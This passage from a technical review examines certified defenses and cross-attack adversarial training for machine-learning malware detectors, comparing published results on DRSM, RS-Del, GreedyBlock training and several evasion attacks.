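windows, where the brackets mean rounding up. The extra 1 allows for a patch that straddles a boundary. In the worst case, every window it touches switches from malware to benign. Each switch takes one vote from malware and gives one to benign, so the margin shrinks by 2. If n_m windows vote malware and n_b vote benign, the verdict is safe when n_m > n_b + 2Δ.

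Suppose 16 of a file's 20 windows vote malware and 4 vote benign. A patch that touches 3 windows can at worst change the count to 13 against 7, so the file still counts as malware. A patch that touches 5 can change it to 11 against 9, and one that touches 6 can produce a tie, which Saha and colleagues also treat as malware. A patch that touches 7 might flip the verdict. In a 2 MB input, each window is about 100 KB long, so the certificate for 3 windows covers any patch of up to about 200 KB, whatever its contents.

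Using more windows makes each one harder to classify, because it contains less of the program, but a patch of a given size then affects a smaller share of them. Saha and colleagues trained six versions and reported certified accuracy for patches that touch two windows (Δ = 2). The patch sizes in the table follow from dividing the 2 MB input by the number of windows.

| Windows | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at Δ = 2 | Largest patch covered |
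|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.18% | 12.20% | 512 KB |
| 8 | 97.79% | 40.85% | 256 KB |
| 12 | 95.88% | 46.21% | 171 KB |
| 16 | 93.30% | 49.17% | 128 KB |
| 20 | 91.15% | 52.68% | 102 KB |
| 24 | 90.24% | 53.97% | 85 KB |

The certified accuracies aren't directly comparable, because the later rows refer to much smaller patches. The version with 8 windows looks like a reasonable compromise. It loses less than a percentage point of accuracy, but it provides a certificate for only about 41% of files against patches of a quarter of a megabyte. The figures also combine malicious and benign files, so they don't give the share of malware whose detection is certified.

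*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* uses the same kind of vote and issues certificates for both patches and insertions. It counts padding at the end of a file and injection elsewhere as insertions. The detector can score every chunk of the file, so its certificates need no random sampling and hold with certainty.

Appended material affects the vote differently if the number of windows grows with the file. The old votes don't change, but the new windows may all vote benign. If the vote starts at 16 malicious to 4 benign, an attacker who adds 11 windows can bring it to 16 to 15, which is still a detection. Adding 13 windows would be enough to change the result to benign, 17 to 16. A monotonic classifier's guarantee holds no matter how much material is added.

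Insertions near the start of a file are also a problem, because the formula for Δ assumes that bytes outside the patch stay where they were. If an attacker inserts even one byte at the beginning, everything after it moves along by one place, and the contents of every window change slightly. The windows' verdicts may well stay the same after such a small shift, but the count of touched windows no longer proves that they do. Saha and colleagues class an attack that extends the DOS header, near the start of the file, as fully within their threat model, but its success rate against the various DRSM versions ranged from 1% to 72%, compared with 98% against ordinary MalConv. The shifting of later bytes might explain some of these successes, although many of the attacked files presumably had no certificate in the first place.

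### Random deletion and edit distance

RS-Del, a method by Huang and colleagues, measures changes in *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another. Inserting one byte counts as one edit, however many bytes it shifts. The certificate covers every file within a given number of edits, known as the *certified radius*.

To classify a file, the detector deletes each byte independently with probability p, often 99% or more. A MalConv model trained on such fragments then classifies the remaining bytes. The detector repeats this 1,000 times and takes a vote, where μ is the share of classifications that are malware.

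Suppose an attacker overwrites r bytes. In a fraction p^r of the random deletions, all r of those bytes disappear, and the fragment is the same as it would have been without the attack. The verdict can only differ in the remaining 1 − p^r of cases. The malware share after the attack is therefore at least

$$\mu-1+p^{\,r}$$

and the file remains detected as long as this is at least one half. Insertions and deletions need a longer argument, which uses the longest sequence of bytes that the original and altered files have in common. Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for any mixture of r edits, with overwriting as the worst case.

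With p = 99.5% and a malware share of 95%, the bound stays above one half for up to 119 edits. A unanimous vote extends this only to 138, because at 139 edits the chance that all the altered bytes are deleted falls below one half. The deletion rate therefore limits the radius, however large the malware share. A higher rate raises the limit but leaves less of the file to classify.

The detector can't examine every possible deletion, so it estimates μ from another 4,000 random fragments and uses a cautious lower bound, which lets the certificate hold with 95% confidence. Huang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of Windows programs, Sleipnir2 and VTFeed, with the base model set to a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

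| Collection | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | None |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | None |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

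At a deletion rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 91% for 128 edits. This is far higher than DRSM's, but for a much smaller change. The median radius of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of the file. How much accuracy the detector lost depended heavily on the data. At a deletion rate of 99%, it lost less than one percentage point on Sleipnir2 and 12 points on VTFeed.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why a detector can work from fragments that each contain only 0.1% of a file. Together, 1,000 fragments cover much of the file, and some signs of malware, such as file size or how often each byte occurs, may survive random deletion. Checking so many fragments takes time, though. A single verdict on a 1 MB file took around nine seconds on a desktop computer, using code that wasn't optimised for speed.

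Two changes can make the certificate cover larger attacks. Defenders care more about malware passing as benign than the reverse, so they can lower the share of malware votes needed to flag a file. When Huang and colleagues required only a small share, the median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 for benign ones, with almost no change in error rates. They also tried deleting whole machine instructions instead of bytes. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, clean accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was 137 instructions or other chunks, each of which may contain several bytes.

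The neighbourhood includes many byte sequences that wouldn't run as programs. The guarantee still holds for the few that would, because it covers every sequence within the radius. Covering the others may reduce the classifier's accuracy unnecessarily.

### A noise certificate tested on metamorphic malware

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) claim to certify their detector against metamorphic changes, which rewrite a program's code without altering what it does. The detector reads 2,381 EMBER features in groups of about 50. To classify a file, it makes 50 noisy copies of the feature vector and takes a majority vote. According to the paper, it makes each copy by setting a random 20% of the groups to zero and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 to 10% of the remaining features.

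They calculate the certified radius as

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower}})$$

where p_lower is a cautious estimate of the winning side's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In their example, 90 malware votes out of 100 give a p_lower of about 0.78 and a radius of about 0.23. They conclude that the verdict can't change if the feature vector moves by less than R in L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points.

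The formula comes from work on images by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who add independent Gaussian noise to every input number. It can fail without noise on every feature, and here a given feature receives noise in only 8% of the copies (10% of the 80% that keep its group). For example, suppose the underlying model flags a file if one feature is at most 0.01, a sharp rule of the kind a decision tree can learn, and a malicious file has the value 0. The feature stays at 0 in the 20% of copies that drop its group and the 72% that keep it without noise, and it is also below 0.01 in roughly half of the noisy 8%. About 96% of copies are therefore classified as malware, and with 50 votes the formula gives a radius of more than 0.2.

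If an attacker raises the feature to 0.02, all the copies that keep it without noise switch to benign, the malware share drops to about 24%, and the file evades detection. This change is less than a tenth of the supposedly safe distance. A detector that uses many features may rarely fail this way, but the certificate must hold for every model with the same vote share, because the formula uses no other information about the model.

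Setting groups to zero doesn't restore the guarantee. As with RS-Del, a change to one group has no effect on the copies that drop it. But RS-Del gets a useful radius only because it deletes nearly everything. Here, only 20% of copies drop a given group, and the other 80% might all change their votes.

Even a valid L2 certificate would cover the metamorphic files only if their features moved by less than the certified radius R. With 50 votes and noise of 0.3, R stays below 0.3 even when the vote is unanimous. Giri and colleagues don't report how far the features moved. They report a cosine similarity above 99% for most altered files, but cosine similarity measures only how closely two vectors align in direction. The vectors (100, 0) and (101, 0) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 and are a distance of 1 apart. The paper describes no rescaling of the features, and without it, adding one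 section to a file would change a section-count feature by 1, which is more than R.

The experiments don't fill the gap. An undefended model detected 99.80% of the metamorphic malware, slightly more than the 99.77% it detected in the ordinary test set, so a defense had almost no room to improve detection. The undefended model's detection rate fell to 94.77% only when Giri and colleagues also added synthetic noise to the features. The smoothed model stayed at 99.86%, but it had trained on the same kind of noise, and nobody had to build a working program with the noisy features. In a test on MalConv, 40% byte corruption made the undefended network label nearly everything as malware, so its accuracy fell to 65.54% even though no malware evaded it.

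Giri and colleagues say the verdict is guaranteed within the radius, whatever the metamorphic engine does. But they have neither a valid radius for their noise nor evidence that the engine's changes stay inside it. To check the guarantee, they would need to derive a certificate for the noise they use and compare its radius with the measured distance between each original file and its rewritten version.

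### Certified sets and real attacks

Huang and colleagues measured the edit distance between original files and the versions produced by five published attacks. The table compares these attacks with the assumptions behind the monotonic, window-voting and deletion certificates. The distances are medians over 500 attacked files, and the last column uses RS-Del's median radius at a deletion rate of 99.5%.

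| Attack | What it changes | Edit distance | Only adds material? | One continuous patch? | Within 137 edits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | Header fields that don't affect how the program runs | 17 bytes | No | No | Yes |
| HDOS | Unused bytes in the DOS header | 58 bytes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disp | The location of chunks of code | 17.2 KB | No | No | No |
| Slack | Unused bytes between sections or at the end | 34.7 KB | No | No | No |
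| GAMMA | Adds sections taken from benign programs | 2.10 MB | Yes, apart from header entries | Not always | No |

RS-Del's certificate is large enough to cover HField and HDOS, but neither attack evaded even ordinary MalConv on more than 1% of files. Small edits can matter more against signature-based tools. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of detection rules on a sample of VTFeed files and found that, in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could defeat most of those rules with a change of that size.

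A monotonic guarantee would be most valuable against GAMMA, because such a guarantee holds no matter how much material the attack adds. It would need features that added sections can't lower, which excludes byte shares and averages. None of these certificates covers Disp, which only moves and replaces code.

Some defenses still help against attacks that their certificates don't cover. In tests by Saha and colleagues, the Disp attack evaded ordinary MalConv on 89.5% of files, but evaded the DRSM versions on only 1% to 42%. They suggest that DRSM helps because Disp's changes are spread over many windows and so have less influence on each vote. RS-Del reduced Disp's white-box success rate from 73.8% to 56.7% on Sleipnir2 and from 94.1% to 74.5% on VTFeed. Huang and colleagues ran these attack tests with a deletion rate of 97%, at which no certificate exceeds 22 bytes, so the improvement did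 not come from the guarantee.

The results for GAMMA show that one can infer little from such tests without a proof. When run directly against RS-Del on Sleipnir2, GAMMA succeeded on 54.1% of files, compared with 99.2% for ordinary MalConv. But when Huang and colleagues submitted the files GAMMA had made against ordinary MalConv to RS-Del, 99.6% evaded it. The direct attack had therefore failed to find many of the evasive files that existed.

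## Experiments that train on one attack and test on another

When no certificate covers an unseen attack, researchers have to run the attack to see whether a defense stops it. The most informative experiments train a separate model on each of several attacks, then run every attack against every model. The results form a grid with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack.

### How to read a cross-attack grid

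This invented grid gives attack success rates for three models and two attacks.

| Trained on | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 60% |
| Attack A | 10% | 45% |
| Attack B | 88% | 8% |

On the diagonal, each model faces the attack it trained on, and attack success falls to 10% and 8%, so the training worked against those attacks. The off-diagonal cells, compared with the undefended model in the same column, show whether it also protects against the other attack. Training on A modestly reduces B's success, from 60% to 45%. Training on B leaves A almost as successful as before, so protection can carry over in one direction only.

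Full-knowledge experiments fill in only the diagonal. Rullo gives the example of EXE-scanner, a detector trained only on adversarial examples.

The grid also needs a column for unaltered files, to show whether a model resists attacks only because it flags almost everything.

### An early grid with yes-or-no features

Al-Dujaili and colleagues published a grid of this kind for Windows malware in 2018. They represented each program by which of 22,761 system functions it calls. Their collection had 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign programs. They trained neural networks on 60% of it and kept 20% for testing.

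All five of their attacks are allowed the same changes, which can only add features, and differ only in how they search for which ones to add. dFGSM and rFGSM follow the gradient through fractional values and then round to 0 or 1. dFGSM rounds at a fixed cut-off, and rFGSM at a random one. BGA can add many features at each step, while BCA adds at most one. The fifth attack, by Grosse and others, tries to raise the model's benign output instead of its loss.

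The table gives the percentage of malicious test programs that each model labelled benign. These figures include the 6% to 14% that the models missed without any attack. Bold type marks the diagonal. The last column gives the percentage of benign programs that each model wrongly flagged.

| Trained on | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 | 8.2 |
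| dFGSM | **6.4** | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 | 9.6 |
| rFGSM | 7.0 | **5.9** | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 | 11.8 |
| BGA | 39.6 | 17.8 | **7.6** | 10.9 | 68.4 | 8.2 |
| BCA | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | **7.9** | 98.6 | 9.1 |
| Grosse | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | **15.6** | 4.3 |

Testing a model only on the attack it was trained on can be misleading, as the BCA row shows. Training on BCA reduced that attack's evasion rate to 7.9%, slightly below the rate at which the undefended model missed unaltered malware. But the other four attacks still evaded the BCA-trained model at least 91.8% of the time. BCA was by far the weakest attack on the undefended model, so its examples probably exposed few of the model's errors.

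Training on rFGSM worked much better. The other three gradient attacks each evaded that model on at most 7% of programs, and the Grosse attack's evasion rate fell from 99.7% to 35.0%. To explain the difference, Al-Dujaili and colleagues estimated how many distinct malicious feature vectors each model was trained on. The count for the rFGSM-trained model was about four times that of the undefended model, while the count for the BCA-trained model was no higher than the undefended model's. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because the BGA-trained model was trained on 3.5 times as many vectors as the undefended model and still missed 68.4% of the Grosse examples.

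Some of rFGSM's advantage may come from a greater tendency to label any program as malware. The rFGSM-trained model flagged 11.8% of benign programs, compared with 8.2% for the undefended model. Al-Dujaili and colleagues didn't set the models to a common false-positive rate, so we can't tell from the grid how much of the advantage comes from this tendency and how much from better resistance to the attacks.

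Even so, the differences within rows are too large for false positives to explain. A new search method is one of the smallest ways an attack can differ from those used in training, and it was enough to defeat several of these models.

A year later, *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* reported that adversarial training improved robustness to every attack within its threat model, though it worked best against the attacks used in training.

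### Training on attacks that produce working programs

The 2018 grid contains only feature vectors. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) used three attacks that alter actual Windows programs and are designed to keep them working. IPR replaces or reorders instructions. Disp moves code and fills the resulting gaps with instructions that have no effect. The Kreuk attack adds bytes in a new section at the end of the file. All three are white-box attacks that use the model's gradient to choose their changes. Disp and Kreuk had budgets of 1%, 3% and 5% of file size.

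The main obstacle was computing time. At the speed of earlier work, generating enough IPR examples for one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues sped up the code, spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes, and limited IPR and Disp to 10 rounds of changes per training file, compared with up to 200 in testing.

The experiment started from a trained MalConv. Half of each training batch consisted of new adversarial examples made against the current model, so this was adversarial training and not just retraining. The evaluation attacked 100 malicious files five times each, with each model's threshold set to flag 0.1% of benign files.

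The table gives attack success rates after 55,000 batches, averaged over the three budgets for Disp and Kreuk. The IPR-trained and Disp-trained rows also average over models trained with different numbers of attack rounds.

| Trained on | Disp | IPR | Kreuk | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Disp | **14%** | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| IPR | 81% | **10%** | 83% | 95% |
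| Kreuk, 1% budget | 66% | 16% | **30%** | 90% |
| All three attacks | **14%** | **13%** | **21%** | 91% |

In the best configuration, Disp training reduced that attack's success from 90% to 5%. The off-diagonal results depend on the pair:

- Disp training helped against IPR, whose success fell from 26% to 15%. It helped less against Kreuk, which fell from 84% to 65%.
- Kreuk training reduced IPR's success to 16% and Disp's from 90% to 66%.
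- IPR training had little effect on Disp, which fell only to 81%, and almost none on Kreuk.

Training on Disp or Kreuk therefore gave partial robustness to the other attack and to IPR, but training on IPR gave barely any robustness to Disp or Kreuk. A defender who trained only on Disp would still miss about two-thirds of the Kreuk examples.

Lucas and colleagues repeated the Disp and IPR training on AvastNet, another network that reads raw bytes, and found the same general pattern. They didn't train AvastNet on Kreuk examples.

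To resist an attack, the model had to be trained on examples whose changes were chosen to fool it, not just on examples with the same type of change. Training on examples in which code was moved as in Disp, but the replacement instructions were chosen at random, reduced Disp's success rate only from 90% to 78%. Comparable training on optimised Disp examples reduced it to 13%. Training on examples with random bytes appended also did little to reduce Kreuk's success.

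### Larger budgets and other file changes

The 2023 study also tested models against attacks with larger budgets than those used in training. Disp attacks had an average success rate of 20% across all three test budgets against a model trained only on Disp examples at the 1% budget. Training on all three budgets lowered this only to 16%, so most of the protection against Disp extended to changes up to five times as large as those in training.

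For the Kreuk attack, adding larger budgets to the training made the model worse. The version trained on all three budgets detected only 17% of unaltered malware, and the attack's success rate rose to 94%. Many of those files might have gone undetected without any attack, so the 94% mostly reflects the model's failure to detect even unaltered malware.

Lucas and colleagues also tested the model trained on all three attacks against a tool from other researchers. The tool renames, extends and adds sections of a program and breaks its checksum, a number used to detect corruption. Robust accuracy rose from 23% for the original model to 49% for the trained one, but about half the altered files still evaded detection. Adding a section resembles what the Kreuk attack does, so the test was not entirely new to the model. Five of the tool's seven transformations also sometimes produced broken programs,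 which a real attacker couldn't use.

### Greedy-training and GreedyBlock-training

Defenders could train much faster if the altered files didn't have to run. Greedy-training, which the 2023 study introduced, finds the bytes that most influence the model's verdict and replaces a small share of them with values chosen to mislead it. The resulting file is usually not a valid program. After 55,000 batches with a 1% budget, the Disp attack succeeded 67% of the time, IPR 22% and Kreuk 54%. All three rates were lower than against the undefended model, although the defended model had not trained on examples from any of these attacks. However, detection of unaltered malware fell from 96% to 86%.

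Lucas, Lin and colleagues improved the method in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024) and called the new version GreedyBlock-training. It puts the misleading bytes in one to five continuous blocks instead of scattering them through the file. It also alters only one file per batch instead of half the batch, and randomly switches off parts of the network's input and internal layers during training. These changes are meant to stop the model from relying on a few bytes.

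The next table compares the best GreedyBlock model with earlier models. The Disp and Kreuk cells give success rates at budgets of 1%, 3% and 5%, in that order.

| Training | IPR | Disp | Kreuk | Unaltered malware detected | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 78%, 94%, 99% | 65%, 90%, 95% | 96% | Not given |
| IPR, Disp and Kreuk | 13% | 10%, 12%, 21% | 9%, 21%, 33% | 91% | 173 days |
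| Greedy | 30% | 55%, 69%, 79% | 49%, 64%, 70% | 76% | 2 days |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 5%, 10%, 16% | 8%, 15%, 17% | 96% | 11 days |

In every column, the GreedyBlock model did better than the model trained on all three attacks, and it used about a sixteenth of the computing time. No attack in the table succeeded on more than 17% of files. The comparison with the older Greedy-training is less fair because its figures match those from the 2023 study after only 10,000 batches, before the model had recovered some of its accuracy.

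But the three attacks were not fully unseen, because Lucas, Lin and their co-authors used them for tuning. They trained 375 models with different settings, ran the attacks on them, and reported the most robust one. They also chose continuous blocks partly to imitate Disp and Kreuk. The result therefore shows that invalid examples that take little compute can replace ones that take a lot when the defender knows which attacks to expect. Choosing the best of 375 models on the same 100 files may also have favoured a lucky result.

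The 375 models also provide evidence about transfer. Lucas and colleagues tried to predict each model's robustness from quick measurements, to avoid running Disp and IPR on all of them. The Kreuk attack takes about five seconds per file, and their selection method picked its success rate as an input for every predictor in their first two tests. In the first test, the correlation between predicted and actual attack success was 0.96 for IPR and 0.86 for Disp.

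Some of those models were so inaccurate that they were easy to tell apart from the rest. When the researchers kept only models that detected at least 80% of unaltered malware, the correlations fell to 0.81 and 0.79. In a third test, they repeatedly discarded the less promising models, and the correlation between predicted and actual robustness was only 0.06 among the 12 that remained. Resistance to Kreuk may help identify poor models, but good models still need to be tested against the other attacks.

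### Nine detectors against PGD and MalGuise

In their 2026 study of drift-adaptive detectors, Li and colleagues chose two attacks with much less in common. White-box PGD alters the image made from each program, while black-box MalGuise alters the program itself.

They based all nine detectors on AdvDA, with malware from March to May 2024 as the older files. Each month from July to November, they adapted the detectors using 500 labelled files from that month and tested them on the next month's malware. This gave five test windows and allowed for changes in the malware itself, since from July on, 35% to 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before.

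One detector had no defense, six were trained on PGD examples, and two were trained on MalGuise examples. For all the defended versions, the newer training files were altered, but the treatment of the older files varied. For some versions they were left unaltered, and for others they were attacked to make the model misclassify them. For a further PGD version, the older files were altered to change the model's prediction as much as possible, regardless of the correct label.

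The PGD-trained detectors received new examples throughout training. The MalGuise examples were made in advance against the undefended model, so training on them is closer to adversarial retraining. In testing, both attacks ran against the finished detectors.

The table gives averages over the five windows and over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

| Training attack | Older files | PGD success at 8/255 | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware detected |
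|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaltered | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD at 2/255 | Unaltered | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% |
| PGD at 2/255 | Altered to cause errors | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD at 2/255 | Altered to change predictions | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% |
| PGD at 8/255 | Unaltered | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% |
| PGD at 8/255 | Altered to cause errors | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| PGD at 8/255 | Altered to change predictions | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% |
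| MalGuise | Unaltered | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise | Altered to cause errors | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on MalGuise reduced that attack's success rate from 12.9% to 5.1%, with almost no loss in detection of unaltered malware. Altering the older files as well reduced it to 3.2%, but that detector caught only 31.3% of unaltered malware and took about 77 times as long to train as the undefended one. PGD succeeded against both defended detectors on every file, at perturbation limits of 2/255 and 8/255.

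PGD training had no consistent effect on MalGuise's success rate. MalGuise succeeded 10.2% to 15.0% of the time against the six PGD-trained detectors, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. These differences are small compared with the variation between months, which had a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points for the undefended detector.

Robustness to PGD also depended heavily on the budget. The best detector trained at 2/255 limited PGD to 3.2% success at the same budget, but the rate rose to 75.9% when the attack used 8/255. Training at 8/255 reduced the 8/255 attack's success rate to 12.1% but lowered detection of unaltered malware by 9 percentage points. Li and colleagues call it "robustness overfitting" when a model learns to resist changes up to the size used in training but not much larger ones.

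### How much the 2026 result shows

PGD's 100% success rate may overstate the practical risk, because the altered images need not correspond to working programs. The result shows that MalGuise training didn't make the detector robust in general, but it doesn't show that attackers could hide every malicious file from it.

The test of PGD training against MalGuise is more relevant to real attacks, because MalGuise produces working programs. But the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. MalGuise succeeded on only 12.9% of files against the undefended detector, so a reduction by a quarter, similar to what Disp and Kreuk training achieved against each other, would lower the rate by only about 3 points.

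MalGuise's low starting success rate seems to be due to the detector. When Li and colleagues ran MalGuise against an ordinary MalConv on the same malware, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. They suggest that their image network, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs, is insensitive to small local changes. The result may not apply to detectors that use raw bytes or a list of features.

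The test sets were also small. The researchers attacked only malware that all nine detectors had flagged, so that every model faced the same test. This left between 54 and 541 files for each combination of month and false-positive rate. In the smallest set, a single file changes the success rate by almost 2 percentage points. The rule also favours malware that is easy to detect, because even the weakest detector, which catches less than a third of unaltered malware, had to flag each file.

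### Why the studies reach different answers

The 2023 study found partial transfer and the 2026 study found none, but the results are compatible. The most important difference is probably how similar the training and test attacks are. Disp and Kreuk both insert continuous stretches of bytes optimised to mislead the model, although in different parts of the file. A model that learns to give such stretches less weight has some protection against both.

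Several results from Lucas and colleagues support this explanation. Training on Disp with one round of changes reduced Kreuk's success from 84% to 79%. Training with ten rounds, which gave Disp more opportunity to optimise its inserted bytes, reduced it to 55%. Greedy-training, which keeps the misleading bytes but drops the requirement that the program must work, also helped against all three attacks. IPR doesn't insert stretches of misleading bytes, and training on it gave almost no protection against Kreuk.

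PGD and MalGuise have much less in common. PGD makes a tiny change to every pixel, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. A detector can learn to ignore faint changes across an image without learning to ignore larger changes in a few regions. Li and colleagues explain their result roughly this way, though they didn't test which features the detectors had learned.

The same difference may help explain the conflicting results on budgets. A larger Disp budget adds more of the kind of material the model already discounts, whereas a larger PGD budget changes every pixel by more than it did in training. This explanation is only plausible, because the studies also used different detectors, and four times the budget in one isn't equivalent to four times in the other.

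The variety of the training examples matters too. In *REPLICANT*, training against the policy-based attacker protected better against the attacker that optimises each file separately than the other way round. The paper attributes this to the wider range of examples that the policy-based attacker collects while it is still learning. Random rounding similarly gave the 2018 model more varied examples.

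Transfer was also easier to detect in 2023 because Disp and Kreuk succeeded 90% and 84% of the time without a defense, so a 20-point reduction could show up clearly. Neither group ran MalGuise against the Disp-trained MalConv. That would be a better test of whether training on one file-altering attack helps against MalGuise, which succeeds over 90% of the time on an undefended MalConv.

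## Studies of why robustness does or does not carry over

The similarity between two attacks seems to explain much of the difference between the 2023 and 2026 results, but neither study measured it directly. Dyrmishi et al. and Bostani et al. did measure it. Both groups trained models on several attacks, tested them against realisable ones, and then compared what the attacks had changed to find out why some training helped and some didn't.

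### A Windows detector retrained on four attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues studied whether adversarial examples that take little computation to generate but match no working program can replace ones that match a working program but take more computation. Their Windows malware detector was a random forest, a vote among 100 decision trees. It used 24,222 static features, including header fields, imported functions and byte frequencies. The dataset had 8,792 malicious and 8,792 benign files. A packed file's code is compressed or encrypted until the program runs. Half of the benign files were packed, to keep the model from classifying files as malware just because they were packed.

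The researchers ran four attacks on 1,500 malicious files. AIMED makes ten changes to a program file and runs the result in an isolated virtual machine to check that it still works. PGD changes only the feature vector, and does so freely. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that also changes only the feature vector, but its changes must satisfy rules the researchers wrote. For example, the number of imported functions marked as present can't exceed the file's total number of imports. U-MoEvA2 is the same algorithm without the rules. All of MoEvA2's examples satisfied the rules, but that doesn't guarantee that a program with those features exists.

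The defense was adversarial retraining. The table gives the results.

| Retrained on | Robust accuracy against AIMED | Accuracy on unaltered files |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.25% | 90.60% |
| AIMED | 95.24% | 91.20% |
| PGD | 76.83% | 90.60% |
| MoEvA2 | 75.75% | 90.60% |
| U-MoEvA2 | 75.35% | 90.71% |

Retraining on AIMED cut that attack's successes by about four-fifths, and accuracy on unaltered files rose slightly. Retraining on any of the other three attacks made almost no difference. The undefended model was tested on 1,069 malicious files, so the 0.58-point improvement from retraining on PGD amounts to about six files.

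The researchers also increased the number of unrealisable examples from 1,500 to 6,000, using different original files, but robust accuracy stayed flat. They conclude that such examples will never help if they bring no improvement at a small scale, which is a strong claim to base on a fourfold increase.

The AIMED row also needs some caution, because the forest was retrained and tested on the same attack. AIMED changed 266 features in every one of its examples, so the retrained forest may have learned only to recognise the traces that AIMED leaves. Dyrmishi and colleagues had no second realisable malware attack to check this with.

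A parallel experiment on text did include a second realisable attack. It used TextFooler and PWWS, which both replace words with synonyms. On a dataset of offensive tweets, training on TextFooler raised robust accuracy against TextFooler from 11.56% to 43.21%, and against PWWS from 18.45% to 44.95%. But the two attacks make the same kind of change, so this is weak evidence about whether training on AIMED would help against an attack that rearranges code.

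### Botnet traffic, where cheap examples worked

The same researchers got the opposite result with a detector of botnet traffic, the network traffic of computers that an attacker controls remotely. Their realisable attack, FENCE, changes traffic features while preserving the relations between them. For example, if the number of packets changes, the number of bytes must change too. None of the PGD examples preserved these relations.

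The detector was a neural network defended with adversarial training. The next table gives robust accuracy against FENCE for three botnets, with the ROC AUC on unaltered traffic in brackets.

| Botnet | No defense | Trained on PGD | Trained on FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% (97.54%) | 100% (97.30%) | 100% (96.61%) |
| Rbot | 84.85% (63.52%) | 100% (63.52%) | 100% (59.64%) |
| Virut | 70.84% (79.96%) | 100% (78.75%) | 100% (71.91%) |

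Training on PGD attacks stopped FENCE attacks as completely as training on FENCE attacks did, and it reduced accuracy less. On Virut, AUC fell by about 1 point with PGD training and 8 points with FENCE training.

Neris provides the best evidence, because the undefended models for the other two botnets already resisted most attacks. The Rbot model, with an AUC of 50%, was also no better than guessing to begin with. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so these figures can't show whether the trained models also flagged more normal traffic.

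### Direction and aggressiveness

To explain why PGD training worked for botnets and failed for malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the adversarial examples in two ways.

The first measure is cosine similarity, which they use to compare the directions of two attacks. For each original sample, they compute the similarity between the vectors formed by the realisable and the unrealisable attack, then average over all samples. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

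They call the second measure *aggressiveness*. It compares how far an attack moves a sample with how far the sample was from the nearest example of the class that the attacker wants to imitate:

$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

x is the original sample, x̂ is the adversarial example, and D is the straight-line distance. The reference point xⁿⁿ is the closest unaltered sample that the model correctly places in the target class, such as the nearest correctly classified benign file. If a malicious file is 10 units from that benign file and an attack moves it 5 units, the aggressiveness is 0.5. Dividing by the reference distance is meant to make the values comparable between tasks whose features have different scales.

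The table compares each low-compute attack with the realisable attack it was supposed to stand in for. In the text rows, the low-compute attack is DeepWordBug, which introduces spelling errors, and the realisable attack is TextFooler.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap attack | Aggressiveness, realisable attack | Did cheap examples help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware (PGD, AIMED) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | No |
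| Neris botnet (PGD, FENCE) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Fully |
| Rbot botnet (PGD, FENCE) | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Fully |
| Virut botnet (PGD, FENCE) | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Fully |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partly |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partly |

The malware row stands out on both measures. On average, PGD moved a malicious file by only 2% of the distance to the nearest benign one, while AIMED moved it many times that distance. Learning to flag slightly altered malware is unlikely to help a forest flag malware that has moved much farther. MoEvA2 and U-MoEvA2 had almost the same values as PGD.

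The attacks also changed different features. PGD altered nearly all of them, while the two versions of MoEvA2 altered only those related to byte frequencies. AIMED also altered byte-frequency features, but many of its other changes affected the features that record imported functions. It did not change the features for imported libraries, because none of its transformations imports a library.

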